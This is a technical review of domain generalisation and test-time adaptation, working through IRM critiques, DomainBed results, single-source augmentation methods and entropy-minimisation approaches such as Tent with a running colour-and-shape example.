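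The result for non-linear features is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all source inputs and follows ERM on all other inputs. In high dimensions, the source inputs where it follows ERM are so rare that the IRM penalty is close to zero. In a target far enough from every source, the model follows ERM on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features also reverse, it can be wrong on more than 97% of those inputs.

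These results show that the objective permits bad solutions, but not that ordinary training finds them. On Colored MNIST it evidently did not. That task is also easy by the standard of the linear theorem, because it has two sources and only one unstable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee only for the linear case, and it required even more sources, though they remarked that two were often enough in their experiments. The critique shows that this success can't be assumed to be typical.

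A relation that holds everywhere can still be less useful in a new domain. Suppose a laboratory test is always right when it gives a clear result, which happens for 90% of patients in the source hospitals but only 20% in the target, and doctors have to guess for the rest. The meaning of each result is the same everywhere, yet accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. If a hospital can afford only one test, another that is right 80% of the time everywhere would be safer, but the first is more accurate in the source hospitals. More generally, Kamath and colleagues point out that when several invariant predictors exist, the one that does best on the sources may do badly elsewhere.

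Adding source domains can make generalisation worse. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves that if features must look the same in every source, given the label, then each extra source can only reduce how much the features reveal about the label. In the paper's experiments with a fixed training budget, target accuracy first rose with the number of sources and then fell.

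Discarding information can help, and the developer in the example should discard colour. But suppose there is a third source in which shape matches the label 70% of the time instead of 75%. Shape then fails a strict test of invariance and no useful feature is left, although the shape rule would be right at least 70% of the time in every domain. A penalty such as IRM's is less strict, because a small difference between sources increases it only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues instead require features to be stable only within subsets of the sources, which are learned during training, and they report better results on standard benchmarks.

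### How many domains are enough

Dwork, Hu and Shao again assume that domains are random draws, and ask how many domains a learner must see. Beyond that, they assume only that some model in the class has fairly low error on every domain. The learner must find a model whose error is below a threshold τ on nearly all future domains, which is stricter than requiring a low average error across domains.

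The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. A class of models "shatters" a set of domains if, for every subset, some model in the class has error below τ − m on each domain in the subset and above τ on each of the others, where m is a fixed margin. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. If the class shatters a set, a model's success on some of those domains is no evidence that it will succeed on the rest.

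In the colour-and-shape example, let colour match the label with any frequency from 0 to 100%, and set τ at 30% and m at 4 points. Two domains, one at 90% and one at 10%, are enough to see the idea:

- The shape rule succeeds in both.
- The colour rule succeeds only in the 90% domain.
- The reversed colour rule succeeds only in the 10% domain.
- A rule that always predicts 1 fails in both.

The class therefore shatters this pair of domains. The error of a fixed rule changes linearly with the reliability of colour, so a rule that does well at two levels of reliability also does well at every level between them. This means the class cannot shatter any three domains, so its dimension is 2.

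Dwork, Hu and Shao prove upper and lower bounds on the number of domains needed, in terms of the domain shattering dimension, that match up to logarithmic factors. They also relate this dimension to the VC dimension, a standard complexity measure equal to the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order d · log(1/m). Any class that can learn a single domain from a finite sample can therefore generalise across domains from a finite number of them, as long as one good model for all of them exists. The number can be much smaller than d suggests, because it also depends on how varied the domains are. If all the domains are similar enough, the domain shattering dimension is 1.

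### Competing with the surviving models

Hospitals that contribute data are rarely a random sample of the places that need the model. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) therefore don't assume that domains are drawn at random. They want to use data from well-funded research hospitals to build diagnostic tools for rural populations, and they let an adversary choose the sources and the target. No learner can guarantee a low error under those conditions, so they set a different goal. They rule out every model in the class whose error exceeds a limit β on any source. On any target, the learner's model must then do at least as well as the worst remaining model, to within a small margin ε.

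With the two sources in the example and β at 25%, four of the 16 possible rules remain: the colour rule, the shape rule, a rule that predicts 1 if either feature points to 1, and a rule that predicts 1 only if both do. The colour rule does worst on the target, so the learner is guaranteed only an error of at most 90%, which is worthless. If the developer adds a third source in which colour matches the label 60% of the time, only the shape rule remains, and the guarantee improves to 25%. How good the guarantee is depends on which rules the sources rule out, and it requires no assumption about how similar the sources are to the target.

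The main result concerns the number of labelled examples. Let k be the number of sources, d the VC dimension, δ the permitted chance of failure, and α an error that some model in the class achieves on every source. In the worst case, and up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

β / (β − α)² · k · (d + ln(1/δ))

source examples in total. If survivors may exceed the limit on a fraction q of the sources, 1/q replaces k, and the total no longer depends on the number of sources. Take 1,000 hospitals, d = 100, α = 5%, β = 10% and δ = 1%. The strict formula gives about 4.2 million examples. Tolerating failure at 1% of the hospitals reduces this to 420,000, and tolerating it at 10% reduces it to 42,000. Only the ratios mean much here, because the formula leaves out constants.

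The saving is so large because, in the hardest strict problems, each bad model fails at only one hospital, and the learner has to sample every hospital thoroughly to detect it. When a model has to fail at more than 1% of hospitals to count as bad, the learner will detect it by sampling hospitals at random.

But the exceptional hospitals may be the ones that matter. Suppose colour is 90% reliable at 995 of the 1,000 hospitals and reversed at the other five. The strict test rejects the colour rule because of those five, which are the only evidence against it, while a test that allows failure at 1% of hospitals accepts it. Relaxing the test makes sense if a developer believes that the odd sources are mistakes or anomalies, but it is dangerous if they are early examples of what the target will be like.

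Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also show that labelled data from the target leaves the worst-case need for source data essentially unchanged until the number of target labels reaches the order of (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², which is enough to learn from the target alone. With d = 100 and ε = 5%, this is around 40,000 labels.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which ten target labels almost always settled whether colour or shape had reversed, because there were only two candidates and they disagreed often. Ten labels can't pick out one model from an enormous class, so target labels are most useful after something else, such as source data or knowledge of the subject, has reduced the candidates to a few.

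### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation algorithms, but had evaluated them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them fairly, with seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, and nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and several that align features across sources. They held out each domain in turn and trained on the others, trying 20 random hyperparameter settings for every algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

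They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings, each with its own assumption about the target:

- **Source validation** keeps the settings that do best on held-out examples from the sources. It assumes that the target resembles them.
- **Leaving out one source** trains on all the sources but one, tests on that one, and averages over all the choices. It assumes that source and target domains are draws from one distribution.
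- **Oracle selection** uses target labels. They included it only to see how much better the choice of settings could be.

| Way of choosing settings | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best algorithm, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one source | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

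No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. ERM's own average differed by five points between the worst and best ways of choosing them. With source validation, ERM's average was also higher than the best published result on each of the four datasets they compared. They attribute this to a larger network, random image distortions and careful tuning, all of which the competing methods could have used too. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of weak baselines, but it doesn't rule out that the other algorithms could help.

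Colored MNIST accounts for most of the movement. Without it, ERM's averages would be 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. ERM's 52.0% is also not comparable with the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for IRM, because DomainBed averages over three held-out domains. When the domain with reversed colours is one of the sources, colour is nearly useless in the pooled data and ERM learns shape. Under the colour-and-shape example, ERM should therefore score about 75% on each of the other two domains and 10% on the reversed one. These accuracies average 53%, which is very close to the reported figure but far from the accuracy expected on any single domain.

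Leaving out one source probably works so badly here because only two sources remain after the target is set aside. Each trial model then trains on a single source, where colour looks dependable. IRM's result with oracle selection shows that good settings were among the 20, but the source data gave no way of recognising them. Choosing γ in the example poses the same difficulty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a method for choosing its settings is incomplete.

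"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" questions whether the datasets it uses are suitable tests. It notes that a network trained only on photographs has no obvious reason to recognise cartoons, and that a developer who needed to classify cartoons would simply label some.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons have mostly confirmed that ERM is hard to outperform. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues in which carefully tuned versions of ERM were highly competitive with specialised methods on the standard benchmarks.

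The largest recent study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It compares ERM with eight specialised methods on 95 transfers between domains, using 7,402 trained networks. The researchers chose all settings by source validation. The table gives average accuracy for four of the tasks with several sources, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target itself.

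| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The paper's summary describes the gains over ERM as "marginal". That is true of the sentiment task but not of the motor faults, where the best method gained more than eight points. The "best" column overstates the advantage of the specialised methods, because a developer would have to pick one before seeing any target results. The method that came first on the kitchen videos came last on the motor faults, slightly behind ERM.

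Even so, the full results are more encouraging than the summary. The study reports ten averages for training on several sources, counting each combination of inputs separately, and three of the eight specialised methods beat ERM in all ten. MOOSA, the strongest of the three, beat it by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. It gives the network extra tasks during training, such as predicting one kind of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made from several kinds. JAT, another of the three, uses gradient reversal to make the domains indistinguishable, and beat ERM by between 0.5 and 4.1 points. A developer with this kind of data would have good reason to try MOOSA.

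These methods close only a small part of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target domain. In the hardest motor-fault transfer, ERM scored 42% and MOOSA 51%, while a model trained on the target scored 99.8%. The task is therefore almost perfectly solvable with labelled examples from the motor's new operating conditions. Adding a third kind of input did not reliably help, and accuracy fell for every method when the researchers corrupted or removed an input.

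## Generalising from a single source domain

A developer with several source domains can compare them to find out which relations between features and label change. One source doesn't allow this comparison, and collecting more data from it doesn't make up for that. In the colour-and-shape example, even unlimited source data would not show whether colour's or shape's relation to the label will reverse in the target.

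### What one source cannot show

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show how the missing information disappears when a developer merges two domains into one dataset. They describe two possible origins for the same data:

- Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both domains, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- Colour matches the label 85% of the time in both domains, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

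In either case, both features match the label for 63.75% of the merged objects, only colour for 21.25%, only shape for 11.25%, and neither for 3.75%. The merged datasets are statistically identical, so no algorithm can tell from them which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the spurious features are related to the label, some other process with different stable features could have produced the same merged data.

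They also built both versions from coloured digits and tested models in a domain where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Has domain labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

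Every method without domain labels failed on one of the two versions. Environment inference, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), trains an ordinary model, uses it to guess how the examples divide into domains, and then looks for features that are stable across the guessed domains. The method works best if the first model relies only on the spurious feature. When colour was the stable feature, the first model relied on it, and the method then wrongly discarded it.

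Information such as dates or locations can help recover the hidden domains. A hospital with ten years of dated scans may therefore have several source domains, even if it stores the scans as one dataset.

Without such information, the developer has to decide what the model should ignore. One way to train it to ignore a feature is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples with their labels unchanged. In the colour-and-shape example, the developer could set each object's colour or shape by coin flip.

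| Randomised in training | Best rule for the altered data | Accuracy on original source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Colour | 90% | 10% |
| Colour | Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Shape | Colour | 90% | 10% |
| Both | None better than guessing | 50% | 50% |

Randomising colour works because the developer already knows that colour is unreliable. Accuracy on held-out source data would favour randomising shape instead. The best rule switches from colour to shape once more than 37.5% of objects have random colours, because colour then matches the label less than 75% of the time. Adding one randomly coloured copy of each object to the original data would be enough, since half the objects would then have random colours.

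### Minimising the worst case

Many methods for a single source S start from the worst-case aim described earlier, with the possible targets limited to distributions near the source:

minimise over h: max ε_T(h), where the maximum is over all T with D(S, T) ≤ ρ.

Here D is a distance between distributions and ρ is the largest shift the developer wants to guard against. D is usually a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. It can compare the source with domains whose inputs never occur in the source. Examples with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart, so the labels stay fixed.

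The developer also has to set the cost of changing each feature, and this decides which model is best. Suppose that flipping either an object's colour or its shape costs 1. An adversary with a budget of ρ can flip one feature on a fraction ρ of the objects. The colour rule's worst error is 10% + ρ and the shape rule's is 25% + ρ, both capped at 100%, so by this measure the colour rule is never worse. The actual target is at a distance of 0.8. For a budget that large, a rule that always predicts 1 has a lower worst error than either, because half of the labels are 1 whatever the adversary does.

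If the developer instead rules out changes in shape, the shape rule's worst error stays at 25%, and the shape rule becomes the better choice once ρ exceeds 0.15. The formula is useful only after the developer has specified that colour can vary and shape can't.

### Generating fictitious domains

For images, nobody can search all the distributions within a given distance. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, approximate the search by generating difficult training images. They replace the limit ρ with a penalty of strength γ, and then proceed as follows:

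1. Train the network briefly on the current dataset. In the digit experiments this took 100 updates.
2. Copy images from the dataset and alter the pixels of each copy in small steps, to increase (loss on the altered image) − γ · ½‖features of altered image − features of starting image‖².
3. Give each altered copy the label of the image it came from, and add it to the dataset.
4. Repeat these steps K times, then train the network fully on the enlarged dataset.

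The features are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. Volpi and colleagues measure distance between features because two images can differ in most of their pixels and still show the same thing, as when someone adds colour to a grey photograph. In their experiments, this worked better on unseen domains than measuring distance between pixels.

A large γ keeps the new images close to the old ones. The right value depends on the unknown target, so the method trains seven models, with γ from 1 down to one millionth, and uses the most confident model for each test image.

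This constraint may not work well once a model has learned a shortcut. If a network classifies by colour, its features mostly encode colour, so recolouring an object moves it a long way in feature space. The penalty then discourages the change that would expose the shortcut. The procedure also cannot identify which feature is stable, because the source data are the same whichever feature it is.

Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, object that the constraint keeps the generated images too close to the source. They add an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on source images it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so a high reconstruction error suggests that an image lies outside the source domain. The altered images now increase

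(classification loss) − α · (distance in feature space) + β · (reconstruction error).

The second term keeps the features similar, while the third pushes the image away from the source. Adding the third term increased the measured distance between the source and generated domains from 0.032 to 0.078.

Qiao and colleagues also replace the seven models with one, which they train by meta-learning, or "learning to learn". Each round has four steps:

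1. Generate a new fictitious domain from the source and the earlier fictitious domains, and retrain the auto-encoder on it.
2. Take a trial step that lowers the model's loss on the source.
3. Measure the trial model's loss on every fictitious domain.
4. Go back to the model before the trial step, and update it to lower the sum of its source loss and the trial model's losses on the fictitious domains.

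This favours changes after which learning from the source also improves results elsewhere.

Neither method checks that the generated images still match their labels. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, a longer version of the work, Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) assume that the label stays correct if the steps are small enough. Accuracy was highest with three fictitious domains and fell when more were added. They suggest that each new domain lies further from the source, so the images may eventually lose their meaning.

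### Results on digits and corrupted images

Volpi and colleagues trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested them on photographs of house numbers, digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), computer-generated digits, and handwritten digits from another dataset, USPS. Qiao and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their own method with parts removed.

| Method | House numbers | MNIST-M | Computer-generated | USPS | Average |
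|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.8% | 52.7% | 39.7% | 76.9% | 49.3% |
| Volpi and colleagues | 35.5% | 60.4% | 45.3% | 77.3% | 54.6% |
| Qiao and colleagues, no reconstruction term | 37.3% | 61.4% | 45.6% | 77.4% | 55.4% |
| Qiao and colleagues, no meta-learning | 41.5% | 67.9% | 48.8% | 76.1% | 58.6% |
| Qiao and colleagues, full method | 42.6% | 67.9% | 49.0% | 78.5% | 59.5% |

Most of the gain over the 2018 method came from pushing the images further from the source, while meta-learning added about one point. Even so, the best model misclassified more than half of the house numbers. Qiao and colleagues chose the number of fictitious domains and the value of β based on the resulting accuracy, apparently measured on the target domains, which would mean that target labels influenced the results.

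They also trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested on copies with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. For the mildest corruptions, their method's accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 87.8% for ERM. For the most severe, it was 65.6%, compared with 56.1% for ERM and 58.3% for the 2018 method. The gains varied by type of corruption. At the most severe level, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 45.2% for one kind of noise, but only from 65.9% to 69.4% for fog.

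Qiao and colleagues then gave the model a few labelled target images. Across three transfers between digit sets, its average accuracy rose from 56.0% without these images to 79.5% after further training on seven images of each digit. The gain from those 70 labels was more than twice the full method's gain over ERM in the table, although the transfers were different. If a developer can get even a few target labels, collecting them is probably a better use of time than inventing domains.

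### Choosing what to vary

Other methods use the developer's knowledge more openly, and each assumes something about what will differ in the target. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) surveys many of them.

| Method | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random distortions | Brightness, blur, rotation and so on | New domains will differ in similar ways, and the distortions leave the object recognisable |
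| Style transfer | The visual style of an image | Class depends on content and not on style |
| Random convolutions | Local texture, by applying random filters | Class depends on overall shape |
| Fourier mixing | The strength of each spatial frequency, but not its position | The positions identify the object |
| Edge maps | Everything except outlines | Outlines are enough to recognise the object |
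| Generative models | The whole image, following a description or learned style | The generator can produce realistic new domains and keep the class correct |

In *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) change the network as well as the images. Networks usually rescale their internal signals with averages recorded in training, which may be wrong for a new domain. Fan and colleagues compute the rescaling from each image separately, so the method needs no other target images. Adding this to existing adversarial methods raised average accuracy by 1.6% on digits, 2.7% on corrupted photographs and 6.3% on PACS.

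*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) gives a causal account of when data augmentation should work. It assumes that some features of an image come from its domain and others from its label. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A developer could break this link between animal and background by photographing cows in a desert, but randomly changing the colours of existing photographs may have a similar effect.

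To state the condition, let f be the process that produces an image from domain features d and label features y. An augmentation simulates a real intervention if

aug(f(d, y)) = f(d′, y),

where d′ is a changed version of the domain features. In words, altering the finished image must give the same result as changing the domain features before the image existed. The label features must stay as they were.

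This is stricter than requiring the label to stay correct. A horse is still a horse after a rotation, but horses in photographs are usually upright, and a model can use their orientation to recognise them. Ilse and colleagues found that random rotations sharply reduced accuracy on PACS.

Random hue changes combined with small shifts in position raised ERM's test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 17.1% to 74.1%, about seven points above invariant risk minimisation. Ilse and colleagues chose these changes by training a classifier to identify each image's source domain and selecting the changes that made this hardest. This procedure requires at least two labelled domains, so a developer with only one source can't use it.

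Applying every available distortion, instead of selecting among them, can reduce accuracy. When Ilse and colleagues applied their whole list at once, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 65.4%, compared with 74.1% for the selected distortions. On PACS it was 58.8%, compared with 74.9% for the selected ones and 67.1% for ERM without distortions. Some combinations apparently destroyed the features that identify the class.

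### Choosing a model without a second domain

With a single source, the developer also has no second domain to hold out for choosing between models. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore build an artificial validation set by applying 76 distortions, in ten groups, to held-out source images. If a method also uses these distortions in training, they train it with half of the groups, validate it on the other half, and then swap.

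Across seven combinations of dataset and network, models chosen this way reached more than 98% of the accuracy of models chosen with target labels. Choosing between methods with the artificial set gave 15.4% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than choosing with ordinary source validation. For tuning the learning rate alone, the improvement was 1.6%.

This procedure is useful, but it depends on the list of distortions. In the colour-and-shape example, the shape rule would score higher on a validation set of randomly coloured objects, with 75% against 50% for the colour rule. If half of the set had random colours and half had random shapes, the colour rule would score higher, with 70% against 62.5%. Efthymiadis and colleagues acknowledge that domain generalisation relies on the tacit assumption that people can still recognise the objects in a new domain. Standard image distortions fit that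 assumption because people designed them to leave objects recognisable. There is no equally obvious list of distortions for sensor readings or molecules.

### Shifts outside the generated set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the distributions in the chosen set. In practice even that guarantee is approximate, because the algorithms generate a limited number of images and don't find the true worst case. Outside the set, results can be very poor. Qiao and colleagues trained a model to label every pixel as road, car, sky and so on in simulated pictures of a highway at dawn. On pictures of a New York-like city in fog, their method scored 4.4 and ERM scored 2.7, where 100 is perfect overlap with the true regions, so the model was still useless there despite the improvement.

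Widening the set may help with distant targets but reduce accuracy on nearby ones. In the colour-and-shape example, guarding against a reversal of colour lowers source accuracy by 15 points. Volpi and colleagues found that their method lowered accuracy on USPS, whose digits closely resemble the training digits. They attribute this to a trade-off between near and distant domains. Peng and colleagues keep the source loss in their training objective to protect source accuracy when the fictitious domains are far from the source.

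Training with more distortions does not always worsen performance on unaltered images. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) compares two training recipes for detecting faulty objects in photographs. The recipe with more distortions also performed better on unaltered images. This can happen when the problem is underspecification rather than a structural failure, and the extra variety can even reduce overfitting.

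It also seems sensible to keep some images close to the originals in the training mixture. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared ERM with five augmentation methods under image corruptions, adversarial attacks and domain shifts. Every method that sometimes left images almost unchanged was more robust overall than ERM.

### Comparisons with simple augmentation

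Qiao and colleagues did not compare their method with random distortions, so their results don't show whether adversarial generation is worth the effort. Cho and Chunara (2025) make this comparison in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, using RandAugment, which applies distortions chosen at random from a fixed list.

| Method | Digits | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
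| ERM | 49.3% | 46.4% | 53.9% | 76.9% | 20.6% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 59.5% | 51.0% | – | – | – |
| RandAugment | 71.8% | 49.5% | 50.0% | 72.4% | 23.2% |
| RandAugment with weight averaging | 78.9% | 58.4% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 26.1% |

On digits, random distortions beat the 2020 adversarial method by 12 points. The comparison is imperfect because the older digit results match those that Qiao and colleagues published, while Cho and Chunara describe a different type of network. RandAugment was slightly behind the adversarial method on PACS, and worse than no augmentation on Office-Home and VLCS, a benchmark made from four collections of photographs.

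Cho and Chunara blame conflicts between distortions. In one test, they trained a network on digits rotated 45 degrees clockwise and then retrained it on digits rotated 45 degrees the other way, and its accuracy on the first set fell to 25%. To remedy this, they periodically compare the network's weights with an earlier copy and average the 80% that have changed most. They appear to have chosen 80% using target accuracies, but the other percentages they tried changed the results by less than four points, so this choice accounts for little of the gain on digits or PACS.

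The largest recent comparison also favours simple methods. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 source-target pairs from eight datasets, using more than 100,000 models. Hand-designed augmentations gave the best overall results on both synthetic and real data. These results suggest that traditional augmentation often works on new domains, although that was not its original purpose. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* describes it as improving robustness and accuracy within a domain without explicitly addressing new ones.

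Papers on more elaborate methods continue to report gains. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) uses a text-to-image model to create new domains, and exceeds the previous best average accuracy by 1.6 to 9.6 points on three benchmarks. The largest gain was on VLCS, where accuracy rose from 63.8% to 73.4%. The text-to-image model was itself trained on other images, which may include styles like those in the target, so the method no longer relies on the labelled source alone. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that generated images often lack quality and variety, so a model may overfit to them. It also criticises adversarial methods for making mostly local changes.

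The choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's weights, can matter as much as the method. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), models trained on one domain at a time averaged 44.7% over four benchmarks with one standard optimiser and 51.2% with another. The paper's own optimiser reached 58.5%. A gain of a few points over a baseline is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the baseline was trained equally carefully.

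A comparison should also report how much the training distortions resemble the test shifts, because a high score may only mean that the developer anticipated those shifts. In the study of faulty objects, the larger recipe included the same ranges of zoom and brightness as the tests, so the researchers based their conclusions about robustness on the smaller recipe, which left both out.

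## Adapting a model after deployment begins

A developer who has no target data before release may get some afterwards, because a deployed model meets target inputs as soon as people use it. Hospital B may have nothing to send hospital A in advance, but it produces new scans every day. Methods that learn from such inputs differ in how many they use and how soon they have to answer:

- **Source-free adaptation** uses a stored set of unlabelled target inputs. Hospital B collects scans for a month, adapts the model to all of them, and only then relies on its answers.
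- **Test-time adaptation** uses a stream. The model has to label each scan or small batch when it arrives, and it learns from the scans as it goes.
- **Adaptation to a single input** uses only the scan in question. The model adjusts itself to that scan, labels it, and discards the adjustment.

None of them needs the source data once the model has shipped.

With a stored set, there is time for many passes through the data. SHOT, a source-free method from 2020, keeps the network's last layer fixed and trains the rest. A central part of its loss is

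(average entropy of the predictions) − (entropy of the average prediction).

Entropy is high when a prediction spreads probability across many classes, so minimising the first term makes individual predictions confident. The second term rewards the model for using all the classes about equally often, so that it doesn't become confident by giving every scan the same label. However, if only 5% of hospital B's patients are ill, the second term pushes the model to label too many of them as ill.

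Speed also matters when data arrives in a stream. Researchers usually give a method unlimited time to process each batch. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* instead sends data at a constant speed, so slow methods fall behind. Under this evaluation, SHOT beat SAR, a more elaborate method from 2023.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

The simplest form of test-time adaptation involves no training. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal x in two steps:

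x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β.

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, recorded on the source data, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. The method replaces μ and σ with those of the current test batch.

Suppose a signal has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in the source data, and fog changes these to 150 and 10. With the source statistics, a foggy image with a value of 160 gets x̄ = 3, which would be extreme for a source image. With the foggy statistics, it gets x̄ = 1, the same as a source image with a value of 120. This correction is right if fog has changed the signal in the same way in all the images and the batch contains a typical mix of classes.

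### Lowering entropy

In *Tent*, Wang and colleagues added a training step. For each batch, the method recomputes μ and σ, makes its predictions, and then adjusts γ and β to reduce the average of

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and everything else stays fixed. By default the answers for a batch come before the update, so each update helps only with later batches.

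Wang and colleagues chose entropy because more confident predictions were more often correct on corrupted images, and because stronger corruption raised entropy. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) states the premise more directly: many shifts mainly reduce the model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. If so, restoring the confidence should do no harm and should correct some predictions on images where the model had low confidence.

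Tent's original results were strong. The table shows error rates on two sets of photographs at the most severe level of corruption, and on three sets of digits for models trained on house numbers. Unlike Tent, domain-adversarial training also used the source data.

| Target | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 18.3% |
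| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| MNIST | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| MNIST-M | 39.7% | 39.7% | 37.0% | 33.4% |
| USPS | 19.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 18.9% |

On the corrupted photographs, most of the gain came from the new statistics, not from lowering entropy. Corruption is also a favourable test for these methods, because adding fog to a picture of a dog does not change the label. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies of test-time methods often rely on artificial corruptions.

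*Tent* also reports cases where adaptation did not help. When a model trained on MNIST was adapted to images of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that trained on both datasets together reached 38.7%. Tent also brought no improvement on the re-collected ImageNet photographs, where the shift was natural and its exact nature was unknown.

### Learning from a side task

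Test-time training, an earlier method, gives the model a second task whose answers are known without any human labels. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used rotation: turn an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predict the angle. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Before release, train a network on source images to do both tasks. The tasks share the early layers, and each has its own final layers.
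2. When a test image arrives, make randomly cropped and flipped copies of it, rotate them, and take ten small training steps that reduce the error on the angles. These steps change the shared layers.
3. Classify the image with the changed shared layers and the original final layers.
4. Restore the original network before the next image.

An online version keeps the changes and takes one step per image. It assumes the images come from a single distribution or one that changes slowly.

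The method helps if a step that improves the side task also improves the main one. For a simple class of models, Sun and colleagues prove that this happens when the two losses have similar enough gradients, meaning that similar changes to the parameters reduce both. Their results on video frames illustrate this. Accuracy on dogs was 15.5% when the network was left fixed and 21.6% when it adapted to each frame separately. Accuracy on aeroplanes was 70.2% in both cases, and Sun and colleagues consider the rotation task less meaningful for aeroplanes.

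On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the online version of test-time training had an average error of 20.4%. A domain adaptation method that used the same rotation task, with access to the whole unlabelled test set from the start, had an error of 22.6%. Sun and colleagues' explanation for this surprising result is that the adaptation method has to find features that suit both domains, while test-time training can forget the source.

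### Surer and still wrong

In the colour-and-shape example, half of the objects are round and half are red in both domains, so recomputing the statistics of the two features changes nothing. Lowering the entropy of the model's predictions makes the model perform worse.

Let s be +1 for round objects and −1 for square ones, and c be +1 for red and −1 for green. A model fitted to the source computes the score

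z = 1.10s + 2.20c,

and gives label 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The sign of z always follows colour. On the source, the model's average confidence in its answers is 90%, which is also its accuracy. On the target, its confidence drops to 81% because shape and colour conflict more often, while its accuracy drops to 10%. A developer without target labels would see only the modest loss of confidence, which is just the symptom that Tent is meant to treat.

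Suppose training can change the two weights, 1.10 for shape and 2.20 for colour, to reduce entropy. When shape and colour agree, the model becomes more confident if either weight grows. When they conflict, it becomes more confident if colour's weight grows and shape's shrinks. Because the two conflict in 70% of target objects, entropy falls fastest when colour's weight rises and shape's falls by about 0.6 for every 1 that colour gains. By the time shape's weight reaches zero, colour's is about 4. The model then ignores shape, the one feature that could have helped, and is 98% confident in every answer while still being wrong 90% of the time.

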